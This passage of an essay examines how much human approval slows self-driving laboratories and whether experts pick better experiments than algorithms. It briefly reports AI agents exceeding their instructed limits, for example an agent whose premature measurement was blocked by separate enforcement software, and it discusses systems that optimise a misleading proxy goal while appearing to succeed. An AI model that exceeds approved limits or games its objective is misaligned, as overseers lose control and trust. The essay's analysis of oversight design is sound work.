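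The reply also does not cover every human task in these laboratories. The safety check at Chalmers was a form of approval, because the person doing it could stop a plan. A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher, according to Sisson, but people still set the direction of research and decide what to test next.

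## The case for approving goals and limits instead of experiments

Supervision by exception lets a scientist stop choosing each experiment and still decide what the experiments are for. She sets the question, the search space and the budget, lists forbidden actions, and specifies when the system must call her.

A chemist tuning a reaction might instruct the AI to find the highest yield between 60 and 100 °C, in any of three solvents, within 50 runs. The instructions might also tell it to repeat a reference reaction of known yield every tenth run and call the chemist if the result is off by more than three points. This check would have caught the failing spectrometer lamp in the earlier example without anyone having to read a proposal.

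### Versions from biology, catalysis and X-ray scattering

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, thinks the self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. In an interview with Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News, he compares scientific AI to a driverless car, where people choose the destination but don't have to drive. Scientists would set objectives and constraints, govern risks and interpret results, and the AI would carry out the experiment. He recommends adding a sentence to the AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

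Cong's default rule holds back any action its writer didn't anticipate until a person has reviewed it, whereas a list of forbidden actions would let that action through. His rule is safer but interrupts people more often. *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), which Cong wrote with colleagues, instead proposes that software handle predictable work, such as formatting data and tracking instruments, while people approve steps that are ambiguous, surprising or of high consequence. This would require someone to define "surprising" in terms a machine can check.

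A limit written in a prompt also works only if the model follows it, and GEN notes that AI systems sometimes exceed their parameters. Liu and colleagues put their limits in separate software that the agent could not bypass, and that software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which people configured and checked a safety agent with preset limits, including maximum voltage and power, before AI agents ran the experiments.

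Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter, who work on catalysts, also support the middle view, but for a different reason. According to a summary of their argument in the Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025), testing is usually the slowest step in catalyst research because researchers have to watch a material degrade in the reactor over long periods. They can run only a few rounds, so they have to choose each one well. Current AI can find the best experiment within a given framework but cannot question the framework or redefine the scientific question, so people need to keep control of those. Approval barely slows a laboratory whose tests already take so long, so Scheurer and Reuter's case depends on what people can do that the algorithm can't. They also want AI that can cope when a person changes the experimental loop partway through.

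The third version applies to interpreting measurements. When X-rays scatter off particles in a liquid, the pattern depends on the particles' size and shape, but different structures can produce nearly identical patterns, so an expert normally has to interpret them. *AutoSAS* (Sutherland, Ford and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "human-aside-the-loop" method. The expert lists a few physically reasonable structures in advance, and the software fits all of them to every measurement and picks one. If none fits well enough, it can label the measurement "none of the above".

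The method was tested on an injectable drug formulation containing a surfactant, whose molecules clump together into micelles above a certain concentration. The best version matched an expert's labels about as well as a machine-learning classifier did, scoring 0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also found a second boundary, where micelles begin to make up most of the scattering material, which the expert's simpler analysis could not show. The software analyzed a fixed set of measurements and chose no experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, though, the interpretation of one result determines the next experiment, so a person who stops checking interpretations loses some control over which experiments run.

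The "none of the above" label is a useful call for help only if the system can tell when every candidate structure is wrong. Several of the scores that Sutherland and colleagues used only compare structures with one another, so one structure ranks first even when all of them are wrong. Detecting this requires a separate threshold for how good a fit must be. In their trial, at least one structure always suited the data, so the trial did not show whether the label appears when it should.

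### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people and computers could share control of remote underwater vehicles. It describes ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 7 it acts and then reports, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it decides whether to report. At level 10 it also decides whether to act at all.

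Approving every experiment is level 5, and approving none is level 7 or higher. Supervision by exception uses level 7 inside the limits and level 5 outside them. The agent in Toronto worked this way. It posted its results in a shared project room as it went, and when the software blocked its premature measurement, it posted a request there for the researcher. AutoSAS reverses the roles in levels 2 to 4, since the expert draws up the short list and the computer chooses from it. Scheurer and Reuter's view is harder to place, because they keep the scientific question at level 1 and allow much more automation in planning experiments. The scale rates one decision at a time, so a single rating for a whole laboratory doesn't show who makes each decision.

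### What the argument assumes

The middle view assumes that scientists' attention is scarce, that a few early decisions matter most, and that people can write down limits in advance.

The first assumption is easy to accept for a laboratory that produces hundreds of proposals a day, and a later section covers how careful its reviewers stay. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a campaign can need little human attention. Its system heated spots on a thin film of bismuth and titanium oxides with a laser, identified the crystal structures by X-ray, and chose the next spot, making 120 choices in all. The scientists began with 12 candidate structures, removed some after 45 runs, and cut the list to three after 70.

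Changing the goal twice in 120 experiments took little work, although someone still had to follow the results to know when to change it. *Driving school for self-driving labs* stresses that the experimenter has to monitor progress and adjust the settings, and rarely receives training in how to do so.

The campaign gives weaker support to the idea that the important decisions come early. The scientists removed some structures because the first runs showed that this method could not make them, and nobody could have included that in the original instructions. They also narrowed the search to the aims they had set at the outset, so their early decisions still mattered. Hysmith and colleagues likewise say that the design of the reward function, the formula that defines success for the system, is crucial.

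A chemist who sets a generous measurement budget at the start can slow the search. Liu and colleagues replayed their recorded measurements and let the agent choose which of the 28 samples to measure. With tight budgets, it typically reached the best sample at about the seventh measurement. In the one replay with enough budget for all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best sample at the 21st.

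Researchers also change their minds after approving limits. About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The new limit was harmless, but a laboratory that relies on approved limits needs a quick, recorded way to revise them, or busy people will bypass the procedure. Argonne National Laboratory has tried an "AI advisor" to help scientists revise a campaign as it runs, which a later section describes.

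### When the best result lies outside the limits

The Toronto chemists offered the agent six oxidants, each in four amounts. The best sample used the largest of the four amounts of potassium permanganate. A larger amount might have made more dye or destroyed some of it, but the agent could not find out because it could only measure samples that people had already prepared.

A simple condition that covers this case is to call a person if the best result sits at the edge of the approved range. She can then extend the range in a minute. But the condition becomes less useful as the number of variables grows. Suppose a campaign has ten variables, the best setting is equally likely to be anywhere in the approved space, and "at the edge" means within the outer 5% at either end of any variable's range. The best setting then has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of triggering a call, even though it is always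 inside the approved space. People soon start to dismiss an alarm that goes off in two campaigns out of three.

The condition also misses some better results. Suppose the approved range ends at 90 °C, the yield peaks at 71% at 70 °C and falls to 64% at 90 °C, and a different reaction pathway gives 88% at 105 °C. The system reports 70 °C with confidence and has no data that would lead it to look further. The condition would also miss a better seventh oxidant that nobody thought to list, since a list of reagents has no edge for the search to reach. A chemist reading each proposal might have thought of 105 °C, but proposals for 65, 70 and 75 °C would have given her little reason to. The better safeguard here is to approve a wide space at the start and set its limits by safety rather than by where good results are expected.

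### When every step is allowed and the series is wrong

The Toronto screen also shows how a permitted series could go wrong. Samples treated with hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, used up nearly all of the starting material but made far less dye than those treated with permanganate. If the researchers had told the agent to maximize the amount of starting material consumed, a common and easily measured target, it could have spent its budget refining the wrong reaction while keeping every measurement within the limits. They avoided this by telling it to find the sample with the most product.

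Limits on totals can easily prevent some unwanted series of experiments. If a rule caps solvent per run but not per campaign, a machine can fill the waste drum in a weekend, and adding a campaign cap fixes that. A poor choice of goal is harder to guard against, because the system measures its progress against that same goal and will appear to be succeeding. *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* describes scientific goals as often incomplete, evolving and partly implicit, and lists abandoning a misleading proxy among the decisions that researchers face. Only people who know what they wanted can spot a bad proxy, so they have to look at some results even when no condition has triggered a review. A scheduled review every 20 or 30 runs would be enough in many campaigns, and it takes much less time than approving each run.

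### Approving a rule

People who want every experiment approved object that approving a rule is not the same as approving each experiment it allows. A chemist who allows 41 temperatures, three solvents and four amounts of oxidant has allowed 492 combinations, and she may have considered only a dozen. One of the others, such as the highest temperature with the most oxidant in the most flammable solvent, may be dangerous even though each setting is harmless by itself. A reviewer who had to approve each experiment would at least see that combination before it was run.

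The objection is right about the Toronto system. As Liu and colleagues say, its checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether the chemistry is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits. Software can check all 492 combinations before the first run, which a reviewer won't do, but it can flag only hazards it was built to recognize.

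Failures that trigger no condition are a harder problem. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the things that can invalidate a sound plan in biology. Approving each plan would not reveal a mix-up either. Checking the results might, and the paper calls for instruments that report evidence a machine can verify.

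Supervision by exception can address part of the objection by keeping individual approval for hazardous or irreversible work. Cong's default helps with cases a scientist forgets to list, if the protocol is specific enough that an unusual step falls outside it.

### Calls at night

Opponents object that any call for help stops the machine until someone answers. If calls come at random hours to the nine-to-five reviewer of the previous section, three in four come when the reviewer is away, and the average wait is 15 hours. A laboratory with 20-hour runs can call for help on one run in seven and lose only a tenth of its time. A laboratory with ten-minute runs loses the same share if it calls on about one run in 820.

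Some limits can be enforced without calling a researcher. If an action is forbidden, the software can refuse it and let the system choose something else. Only one of the 12 refusals in Toronto, the premature measurement, needed the researcher. In most of the others, the instrument was busy or the agent had repeated itself, and the agent adjusted without help. A laboratory can also set a doubtful sample aside and continue the campaign, unless the doubt concerns the instrument, which would make every later result suspect too.

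The threshold for pausing a run still has to be chosen. A strict threshold stops the machine unnecessarily on many nights, while a loose one lets it run until Monday with a failing lamp. Choosing well requires a record of which calls turned out to matter, and the Toronto trial could not provide one. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a campaign in which a stated condition pauses the run and a person decides whether to resume it.

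## How much of a discovery cycle is spent waiting for a decision

A laboratory that drops the approval step can save only the time it now spends waiting for approval. In a loop that runs one experiment at a time, each turn takes the execution time E plus the decision latency L. Without the approval step a turn takes E alone, so the loop speeds up by at most

(E + L)/E = 1 + L/E

This is an upper limit because some waits don't delay the work. If a chemist approves the next synthesis while the current one is still in the furnace, no equipment sits idle.

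### A two-week synthesis and a one-hour run

If a synthesis takes 14 days and a chemist takes a day to decide whether to approve the next one, each cycle takes 15 days. Without the day of waiting, the lab could run about 7% more syntheses, or about two more a year.

Suppose a robot finishes a run in an hour, and the nine-to-five reviewer from the earlier examples approves runs one at a time, deciding instantly. She can start a run every hour from nine o'clock to five, which makes nine a day and 45 a week. A robot that didn't need approval would complete 168, or 3.7 times as many. Her robot is idle for the other 123 hours of the week, all outside her working hours: 60 over the four nights from Monday to Thursday, and 63 between Friday evening and Monday morning. If she also takes ten minutes to read each proposal, the weekly total falls by only ten more runs, to 35. A faster reader would therefore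 barely help, but approving runs in batches would, as a later section describes.

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* reports a gap of similar size from a commercial source, Emerald Cloud Lab. The company says a customer who makes full use of its remote-controlled laboratory can process 46,620 samples a year, against 8,880 in a traditional laboratory. This fivefold difference reflects everything that automation changes, though, including the speed of handling samples.

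The time of day a run ends can matter as much as its length. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes a system called SAMPLE that designs enzymes, makes them and tests how well they withstand heat, all without human intervention. A round takes about nine hours, including one to assemble the genes, one to copy them, three to produce the proteins and three to test them. Running continuously, the system could finish its 20 rounds in seven and a half days.

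With the nine-to-five reviewer, a nine-hour round that starts at nine ends after she has gone home, so the laboratory would complete one round each weekday and need four weeks for all 20. If the team cut the round to eight hours, or if she stayed until six, she could approve a second round before leaving, and the laboratory would complete two each weekday.

Delays unrelated to approval can be longer than all of this. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite a protein-engineering project of this kind that took six months, including shipping delays. Its researchers thought it could have taken two months with better planning, and one to two weeks if the equipment had run continuously.

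### A time ledger for catalyst calculations

The closest thing to a measurement of time spent waiting for people comes from computational chemistry. In *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2023) recorded how long each step took in a search for electrocatalysts, materials that speed up reactions driven by electricity. To judge a candidate, a computer calculates how strongly a molecule binds to the candidate's surface. The calculation can take days and uses density functional theory, which predicts a material's properties from the behaviour of its electrons.

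The researchers timed a person and a software package doing the same chores around the calculation, such as building the model surface, writing the input files and copying results into a spreadsheet. The person took 49 minutes and the software about 15 seconds. The software was about 200 times faster, but it saved less than an hour per catalyst.

Calculations also stop with errors, or run out of their allotted computer time, at moments nobody can predict. Somebody then has to notice and resubmit the job. Kavalsky and colleagues call the delay "human lag" and estimated it by simulating 1,000,000 jobs that finish at random times in the week. Kavalsky and colleagues assumed these average waits:

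| When the job finishes | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Weekday, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 1 hour |
| Weekday, 5 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 3 hours |
| Weekday, 11 p.m. to 9 a.m. | 5 hours |
| Weekend | 24 hours |

The overall average lag is about nine hours. Weekdays alone would average just over three hours, so weekends account for three quarters of the lag. A researcher who checked her jobs as often on weekends as on weekdays would remove most of it without any automation.

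Kavalsky and colleagues estimate that full automation makes the whole search about ten times as fast, but only part of that comes from removing human lag. They allow 72 hours for each binding calculation by the traditional route, including lag, and 20 hours by the automated route. The calculation alone takes 46 hours with crude settings, so the other 26 hours are lag. That is nearly three waits of nine hours, presumably because a long job needs attention more than once. The rest of the speedup comes from a better initial guess of where the molecule sits on the surface, which roughly halves the number of steps in a calculation, and from a learning algorithm similar to Bayesian optimization, which reduces the number of candidates to calculate. In a simulated search of about 300 two-metal catalysts, the algorithm found all 33 good ones within 100 attempts, about three times as fast as random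 choice.

| Change | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove human lag | 72 hours per calculation | 46 hours | 1.6 |
| Speed up the calculation | 46 hours | 20 hours | 2.3 |
| Search more efficiently | About 300 candidates | About 100 | 3 |

The three factors multiply to a little over ten. Their sizes depend on the order in which a laboratory makes the changes, because a wait matters more when the work around it is short. Removing a nine-hour lag from a 46-hour job makes it about 1.2 times as fast, while removing the same lag from a 29-hour job makes it about 1.45 times as fast. Either way, removing the lag alone falls far short of a tenfold speedup.

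Kavalsky and colleagues also estimated that replacing most of the calculations with a machine-learning model trained on 10 to 25% of the data would raise the total speedup to between 15 and 20 times. So the largest gains came from faster execution and testing fewer candidates, and a laboratory can have both while a person still approves what runs.

The lag in this study came from managing jobs, not from approving them. A researcher who restarts a crashed calculation doesn't ask whether it was worth running. Approval could take longer, because she has to read and think, or less time, because she can do it before the previous job ends. The study also concerns computational work, which doesn't require buying materials or cleaning equipment. Its waits are based on assumed working habits, its manual timings come from one person, and its search is compared with random choice. Kavalsky and colleagues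 point out that scientists don't search at random, so the factor of three may overstate the algorithm's advantage.

### What an acceleration factor counts

People often support claims about self-driving laboratories with another number, the acceleration factor. It is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. If random sampling takes 60 experiments to reach a 90% yield and Bayesian optimization takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6.

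*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected such figures from the research literature. The factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher in searches with more variables. Most compared the algorithm with random sampling. One of the few comparisons with people was a search for the best synthesis temperature, in which the algorithm needed ten trials and human experts needed 13 or 14, a factor of about 1.3. The figures usually leave out the experiments that researchers ran beforehand to set the boundaries of the search.

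An acceleration factor counts experiments saved, with no reference to hours. It therefore carries no information about the cost of approval, since an algorithm's ten proposals remain ten proposals whether or not a person signs them off. The one-hour robot shows how the two effects combine, starting at nine on a Monday:

| Method | Runs needed | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, unattended | 60 | 60 hours |
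| Algorithm, each run approved in office hours | 10 | 25 hours |
| Algorithm, unattended | 10 | 10 hours |

The algorithm with approval is faster than the unattended robot choosing at random, even though its robot stands idle for most of Monday night. Dropping approval then makes it 2.5 times as fast. This gain is separate from the factor of 6, and citing the 6 as a reason to drop approval counts the algorithm's savings twice. A more efficient algorithm also reduces the total time spent on approval, because the reviewer makes ten decisions instead of 60.

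Discovery can speed up greatly even with people in the loop. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for a catalyst to make propylene, in which scientists inspected the model and edited it by hand as the work went on. The search took five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks for conventional experiments, a roughly twelvefold speedup.

### Cycle times in drug discovery

Drug discovery offers the best picture of a field where execution is slow, because companies have tracked the length of their design-make-test-analyze cycles for years. At AstraZeneca each cycle could take four to six weeks, according to Bio-IT World's *Building a Tech-Enabled Drug Discovery Pipeline at AstraZeneca* (2022). *D2ML* (2026) puts design cycles at around ten weeks and custom synthesis at about $1,000 per compound. The figures may differ because companies count different things, and companies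 that order their compounds from outside probably wait longer.

How the weeks divide is harder to establish. An illustrative breakdown by seongokryu, in *Toward Accelerating the Entire Design–Make–Test Cycle with AI*, is based on timelines that AstraZeneca and others have reported:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Design, including scoring candidates | 2 |
| Synthesis, purification and quality checks | 21 |
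| Assays | 10 |
| Analysis, team review and planning the next round | 2 |
| **Total** | **35** |

Making the design stage a hundred times as fast shortens this cycle by 6%, while doubling the speed of synthesis and assays shortens it by 44%. Even if all four days of design and analysis were spent on people deciding, which is certainly an overestimate, dropping approval would cut the cycle only from 35 days to 31, a speedup of 1.13.

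*Query Matters* estimates that the average new compound takes around six reaction steps to synthesize, and calls one day per step a significant underestimate for difficult chemistry. Automation shortens the chemistry considerably, and deliveries then become the slow part. The company behind *onepot CORE* (2026) makes compounds to order with an automated platform. Its first order, for 50 compounds, took about 12 working days, but synthesis took only one or two of them. The rest was spent waiting for suppliers of the starting materials, and the company later dropped several of those suppliers. By then its fastest order, for 30 compounds, had taken five working days from request to shipment. Ordering from abroad adds at least a week for customs.

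Large companies that test in-house usually have results within a week, according to *Query Matters*, and outside testing can take much longer. *A Fully Integrated Assay Panel for Early Drug Metabolism and Pharmacokinetics Profiling* describes how AstraZeneca runs its standard panel of drug-metabolism tests once a week on all the compounds it has synthesized. If a chemist takes an extra day to approve a compound, it may still arrive in time for the next weekly panel, and its results aren't delayed. But if the extra day makes it miss the panel, even by an hour, its results are delayed by a week.

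Some companies save time by testing the crude reaction mixture without purifying it first, an approach called direct-to-biology. In Biocompare's *How Direct-to-Biology Is Accelerating Drug Discovery*, an industry scientist says that a conventional library of 48 compounds takes two to four weeks from synthesis to assay results, while direct-to-biology work can take under two weeks, sometimes only a few days. AstraZeneca has also tried to reduce the number of cycles it needs, using the prediction platform described in *Augmenting DMTA using predictive AI modelling at AstraZeneca* (2024).

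### The argument that deciding is the slow part

Allan Jordan, who runs cancer drug discovery at the contract research company Sygnature Discovery, disagrees with the emphasis on synthesis and assays. In an April 2026 talk, which the company published as an article, he argues that projects more often stall after the data arrive. He calls the gap between a result and the decision that follows it "white space". He recommends deciding in advance what the team will do if a result is positive, negative or ambiguous, so that it can act as soon as the result arrives.

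As evidence, Jordan cites a project with Storm Therapeutics that reached a preclinical candidate in under 18 months, when the industry average is about four years. The project also used direct-to-biology tests and quicker ways of obtaining crystal structures, so it is impossible to tell how much of the time saved came from prompt decisions. Jordan gives no figure for the white space itself.

He may still be right about drug projects, because the decisions he describes are larger than approving an experiment. A team deciding whether to abandon a family of compounds has to weigh potency, safety and cost, and its members may disagree. They would still have to meet even if an algorithm chose next week's compounds. Under his remedy, people still make the same decision, but they make it before the result arrives, which brings the decision latency close to zero for every outcome they foresaw.

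### Where waiting matters most

Simulated experiments have some of the shortest execution times. *ChemNavigator* (2026) describes a system that invents light-absorbing molecules and tests them by simulation, completing each cycle of ten molecules in about 80 seconds. *Bridging Innovation and Efficiency* (Formica, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews physical laboratories, including Ada, a robotic platform that made and measured 35 thin films in under 30 hours, or about one every 50 minutes. It also covers a Swiss search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into methanol, in which each loop of 24 catalysts took around five days.

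The table gives the bound for these cases and the ones above. The one-hour wait represents a reviewer who is at her desk, and the one-day wait represents a reviewer who is busy or away.

| Work | Execution time | Speedup from removing a one-hour wait | Speedup from removing a one-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated molecules | 80 seconds | 46 | About 1,080 |
| Thin films | 50 minutes | 2.2 | 30 |
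| Enzymes | 9 hours | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Catalyst calculations | 20 hours | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Methanol catalysts | 5 days | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| Drug candidates | 35 days | 1.001 | 1.03 |

Waiting for approval therefore slows discovery substantially in simulation, thin films, flow chemistry and other work where an instrument returns a result within the hour. It slows discovery much less in drug chemistry, in catalyst testing and wherever samples have to age or cells have to grow. The wait tends to be long where several people have to agree, as in Jordan's drug projects, and execution is often slow there too. It can be very short when one researcher is watching one machine, but only while she is watching.

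Laboratories move up this table as their equipment improves. Hebenstreit and colleagues express the effect as a formula for the length of a project:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

They work through a 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of mental work and 12 of laboratory work, including three months in which cells or animals have to grow. Here the acceleration factor is how many times faster a task gets, not Adesiji and colleagues' ratio of experiment counts. If AI gave a factor of 100 for the mental work and 25 for the laboratory work that can be sped up, the project would take 3.6 months. The three months of growth would then make up 83% of the project, up from 8%.

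The same happens to a human decision that stays the same length while everything around it speeds up. If the two-week synthesis at the start of this section took 1.4 days, the chemist's one-day decision would add 71% to the synthesis time instead of 7%. According to seongokryu, AstraZeneca aims for a full cycle of under five days. If synthesis and assays in the illustrative drug cycle shrank to five days in total and people still spent four days on design and analysis, removing those four days would give a speedup of 1.8, compared with 1.13 today.

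These are projections, and practising scientists doubt some of them. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about the assumed speedups, and seven thought the figure for running experiments was too optimistic. Most rated the need for human strategic direction as a minor or insignificant limit on speed. All eight thought the time the scientific community needs to absorb new tools was at least a moderate limit.

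### The records that would settle it

Few laboratories publish the times needed to apply the bound to their work. North Carolina State University's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* presents seven measures that Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani want every self-driving laboratory to report, including how much guidance the system needs, how long it can run without intervention and how long a single experiment takes. A laboratory could report all seven without disclosing how long its proposals waited for human approval.

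Even a published timetable can be ambiguous. The Swiss team ran six loops of around five days each and finished in six weeks. If those were working days, the loops fill the whole six weeks. If they were calendar days, about 12 days went to something else, and it is impossible to tell from the totals whether that was approval, repairs or weekends.

A useful record would show when each experiment's proposal was ready, when a person decided on it, when the run started and ended, and when the analyzed result came back. It would also give the cause of each gap, because machines wait for many things besides approval. Formica and colleagues note that analyzing hundreds of samples can take longer than making them, which leaves the robots idle. Faults also cause gaps. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes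 operators recovering from typical faults by steering a robot arm from a workstation, for example to pick up a dropped vial. Counting such repairs as waits for approval would overstate the time spent waiting for a decision.

The record should also show whether the equipment was free. Suppose a proposal is ready at 5:10 p.m. and the chemist approves it at 9:05 the next morning, almost 16 hours later. If the furnace was busy with another sample until 8 a.m., waiting for her approval delayed the experiment by only 65 minutes.

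Kavalsky and colleagues ask researchers to collect and share such data, including the time they spend monitoring jobs and dealing with failures. Any laboratory whose software already logs its runs could start by recording the time of each decision. To measure how approval affects discovery, it could alternate weeks with and without approval on the same kind of problem and count the confirmed findings from each. It would also have to run some of the harmless proposals that the reviewer rejected to learn how many bad experiments the reviews prevented.

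## Whether experts choose better experiments than the algorithm

As calculated earlier, an approval step saves more time than it takes if the reviewer's judgement raises the share of useful experiments by a factor of more than 1 + L/E, where L is the decision latency and E the execution time. In a search with a fixed target, such as a 90% yield, she has to cut the number of experiments needed by more than the same factor.

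Several teams have run contests between people and algorithms, and the results give some idea of how large r might be. The best-known contests date from 2019 to 2023 and are out of date, because today's models are far more capable. In most of them, people chose experiments from scratch instead of reviewing an algorithm's proposals, so the contests tested the judgement a reviewer would use but not the approval step itself.

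### Knowing where to look

Chip makers use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch narrow holes into silicon dioxide, and engineers must find machine settings that produce the right shape. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, turned this job into a game. The player chose a recipe of 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and a simulator calculated the resulting hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, in line with real costs. The player who reached the target shape most cheaply won. Only about one random recipe in 33,000 would produce the target shape.

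Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. Three Bayesian optimization programs then played 100 games each, starting with no knowledge of the process. Only 13 of the 300 games cost less than the best engineer's. The researchers stopped the others at $105,000, except for one, which reached the target after spending $739,000.

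Kanarik and colleagues next gave the programs the best engineer's first results, along with a narrower range of settings that the engineer had chosen. The table shows how often each method then beat the engineer's $105,000. The figures for random choice are estimates and assume it was given only the narrower range.

| Method | No help | With the engineer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Under 0.2% | 13% |
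| Program 1 | Under 1% | 20% |
| Program 2 | 2% | 43% |
| Program 3 | 11% | 42% |

Narrowing the range made a random recipe 90 times as likely to succeed. Random choice inside the engineer's range would beat the engineer 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best program did when it searched the full range. The engineer's most valuable contribution was therefore knowing which range to search. If an engineer can specify that range before the campaign starts, this result supports having humans approve limits on the search at least as much as it supports having them approve experiments.

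Chemists also started better than an algorithm in a game built on real laboratory data. Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, measured the yield of one palladium-catalysed reaction under 1,728 combinations of base, solvent, temperature, concentration and ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal and tunes its behaviour). Fifty chemists and engineers from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities tried to find the best yield in a web game. They could run five experiments per simulated day for up to 20 days, using their own knowledge but no books. On average, their first five experiments gave better yields than the algorithm's first five, which it chose at random.

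This head start hardly mattered in the end. When the researchers gave the algorithm the chemists' first five experiments to start from, it did better at first and then followed almost the same path as before. In a space of 1,728 reactions, the algorithm soon found the promising region by itself. In the etching game, which had potentially trillions of recipes, it usually ran out of money before finding the promising region.

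### Closing in on the target

Later in both games, the algorithms gained the advantage. Kanarik and colleagues handed the etching search over from the best engineer to the programs at five points. Total cost fell with each later handover up to the third point, then rose. At the third point, the median cost with the best program was $52,000, half of what the engineer had spent alone. After that point, the engineer's additional experiments added to the cost without helping the program much.

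The engineers struggled at this stage because all six measurements of the hole had to be right at once. In 95% of their recipes, they changed only one or two settings from the last attempt, which made each result easy to interpret. The programs changed many settings together and gave no explanation. Kanarik and colleagues warn that "Humans may find it difficult to accept recipes that they do not understand", and that engineers will have to resist stepping in. An approval step late in a search lets them step in at every recipe.

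The etching contest simulated only one process, and it put the programs at a disadvantage in several ways. They could not use the cross-section images that the engineers saw. They ordered one recipe at a time at $2,000 each, while an engineer ordering four together paid $1,250 per recipe. They also had to beat the best of six engineers rather than an average one. But Kanarik and colleagues found the best handover point by trying all five, 100 times each. A real laboratory runs its search once and has to guess, perhaps with help from a tool like Argonne's AI advisor.

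In the reaction game, the algorithm pulled ahead on average after the fifth batch. All of its runs found the best yield, while 28 of the 50 chemists who played came within 1% of it. Some chemists did worse because they stopped early, thinking they had finished. Shields and colleagues therefore recalculated the results as if every early stopper had reached a perfect yield in the next batch. On that very generous assumption, the chemists did about as well as the algorithm.

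The three best sets of conditions all used CgMe-PPh, an unconventional ligand. Shields and colleagues suggest that chemists may favor ligands they know from related reactions, and a reviewer with the same preference might have rejected the winning proposal. In Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021), Benjamin Shields says that "within a space" the software isn't held back by a chemist's biases, but that human expertise will always be valuable in some cases. Chemists had already contributed some expertise to this game by choosing the ligands and solvents that made up the space.

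People can also learn from the algorithm's search. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026) derives a rule for growing gallium oxide films from a Bayesian optimization campaign. A person then followed the rule by hand, changing one setting at a time, and nearly matched the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. A reviewer who knows such a rule is better placed to judge the next proposal than the engineers in the etching game were.

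### Habits that look like judgement

A chemist who rejects a proposal because nobody makes the compound that way may be relying on experience or only on custom. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) tried to distinguish the two in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, a study of metal oxide crystals that form around organic molecules called amines. Of the 415 amines in the published structures, the most popular 17% accounted for 79% of the structures. Three students working on one family of these crystals ran almost every reaction at pH 8, the value in the first published report, according to unpublished laboratory records.

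The researchers then ran 548 reactions with 55 amines, choosing the acidity and quantities at random. Of the 27 popular amines, 17 gave a good crystal at least once in about ten attempts, compared with 21 of the 28 that chemists had used rarely or never. The popular amines were no more likely to work, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in price. Chemists could buy all 55 easily.

Jia and colleagues trained one model on the random reactions and another on a larger set of reactions that people had chosen. On 110 new reactions, the model trained on random reactions predicted the outcome correctly 79% of the time, against 69% for the other. The model trained on human-chosen reactions predicted failure too often and recognized only 46% of the successes, against 85% for the model trained on random ones.

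Approval may not correct biases that an algorithm has learned from published work. If the algorithm avoids unusual amines because chemists have avoided them, a chemist reviewing its proposals is unlikely to notice that those amines are missing. Adding some random experiments would help more.

The study never compared random choice with chemists at discovery, so it doesn't show that random choice is better. The random reactions also relied on chemists' knowledge, since the researchers centred them on published recipes and excluded impossible conditions. In a follow-up test on two amines, the model trained on human choices had 16 of its 20 distinctive predictions of success confirmed, against 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions, so some of what looks like habit in chemists' choices is useful knowledge.

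### Picking from the algorithm's list

*Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019) describes the study closest to an approval step. The researchers, at the University of Glasgow, searched for conditions under which a large cluster of molybdenum and cerium atoms forms crystals. In each of ten rounds, an algorithm proposed 20 experiments, a chemist picked ten, and a robot ran them. The researchers compared these chemist-algorithm teams with the algorithm alone, chemists alone and random choice.

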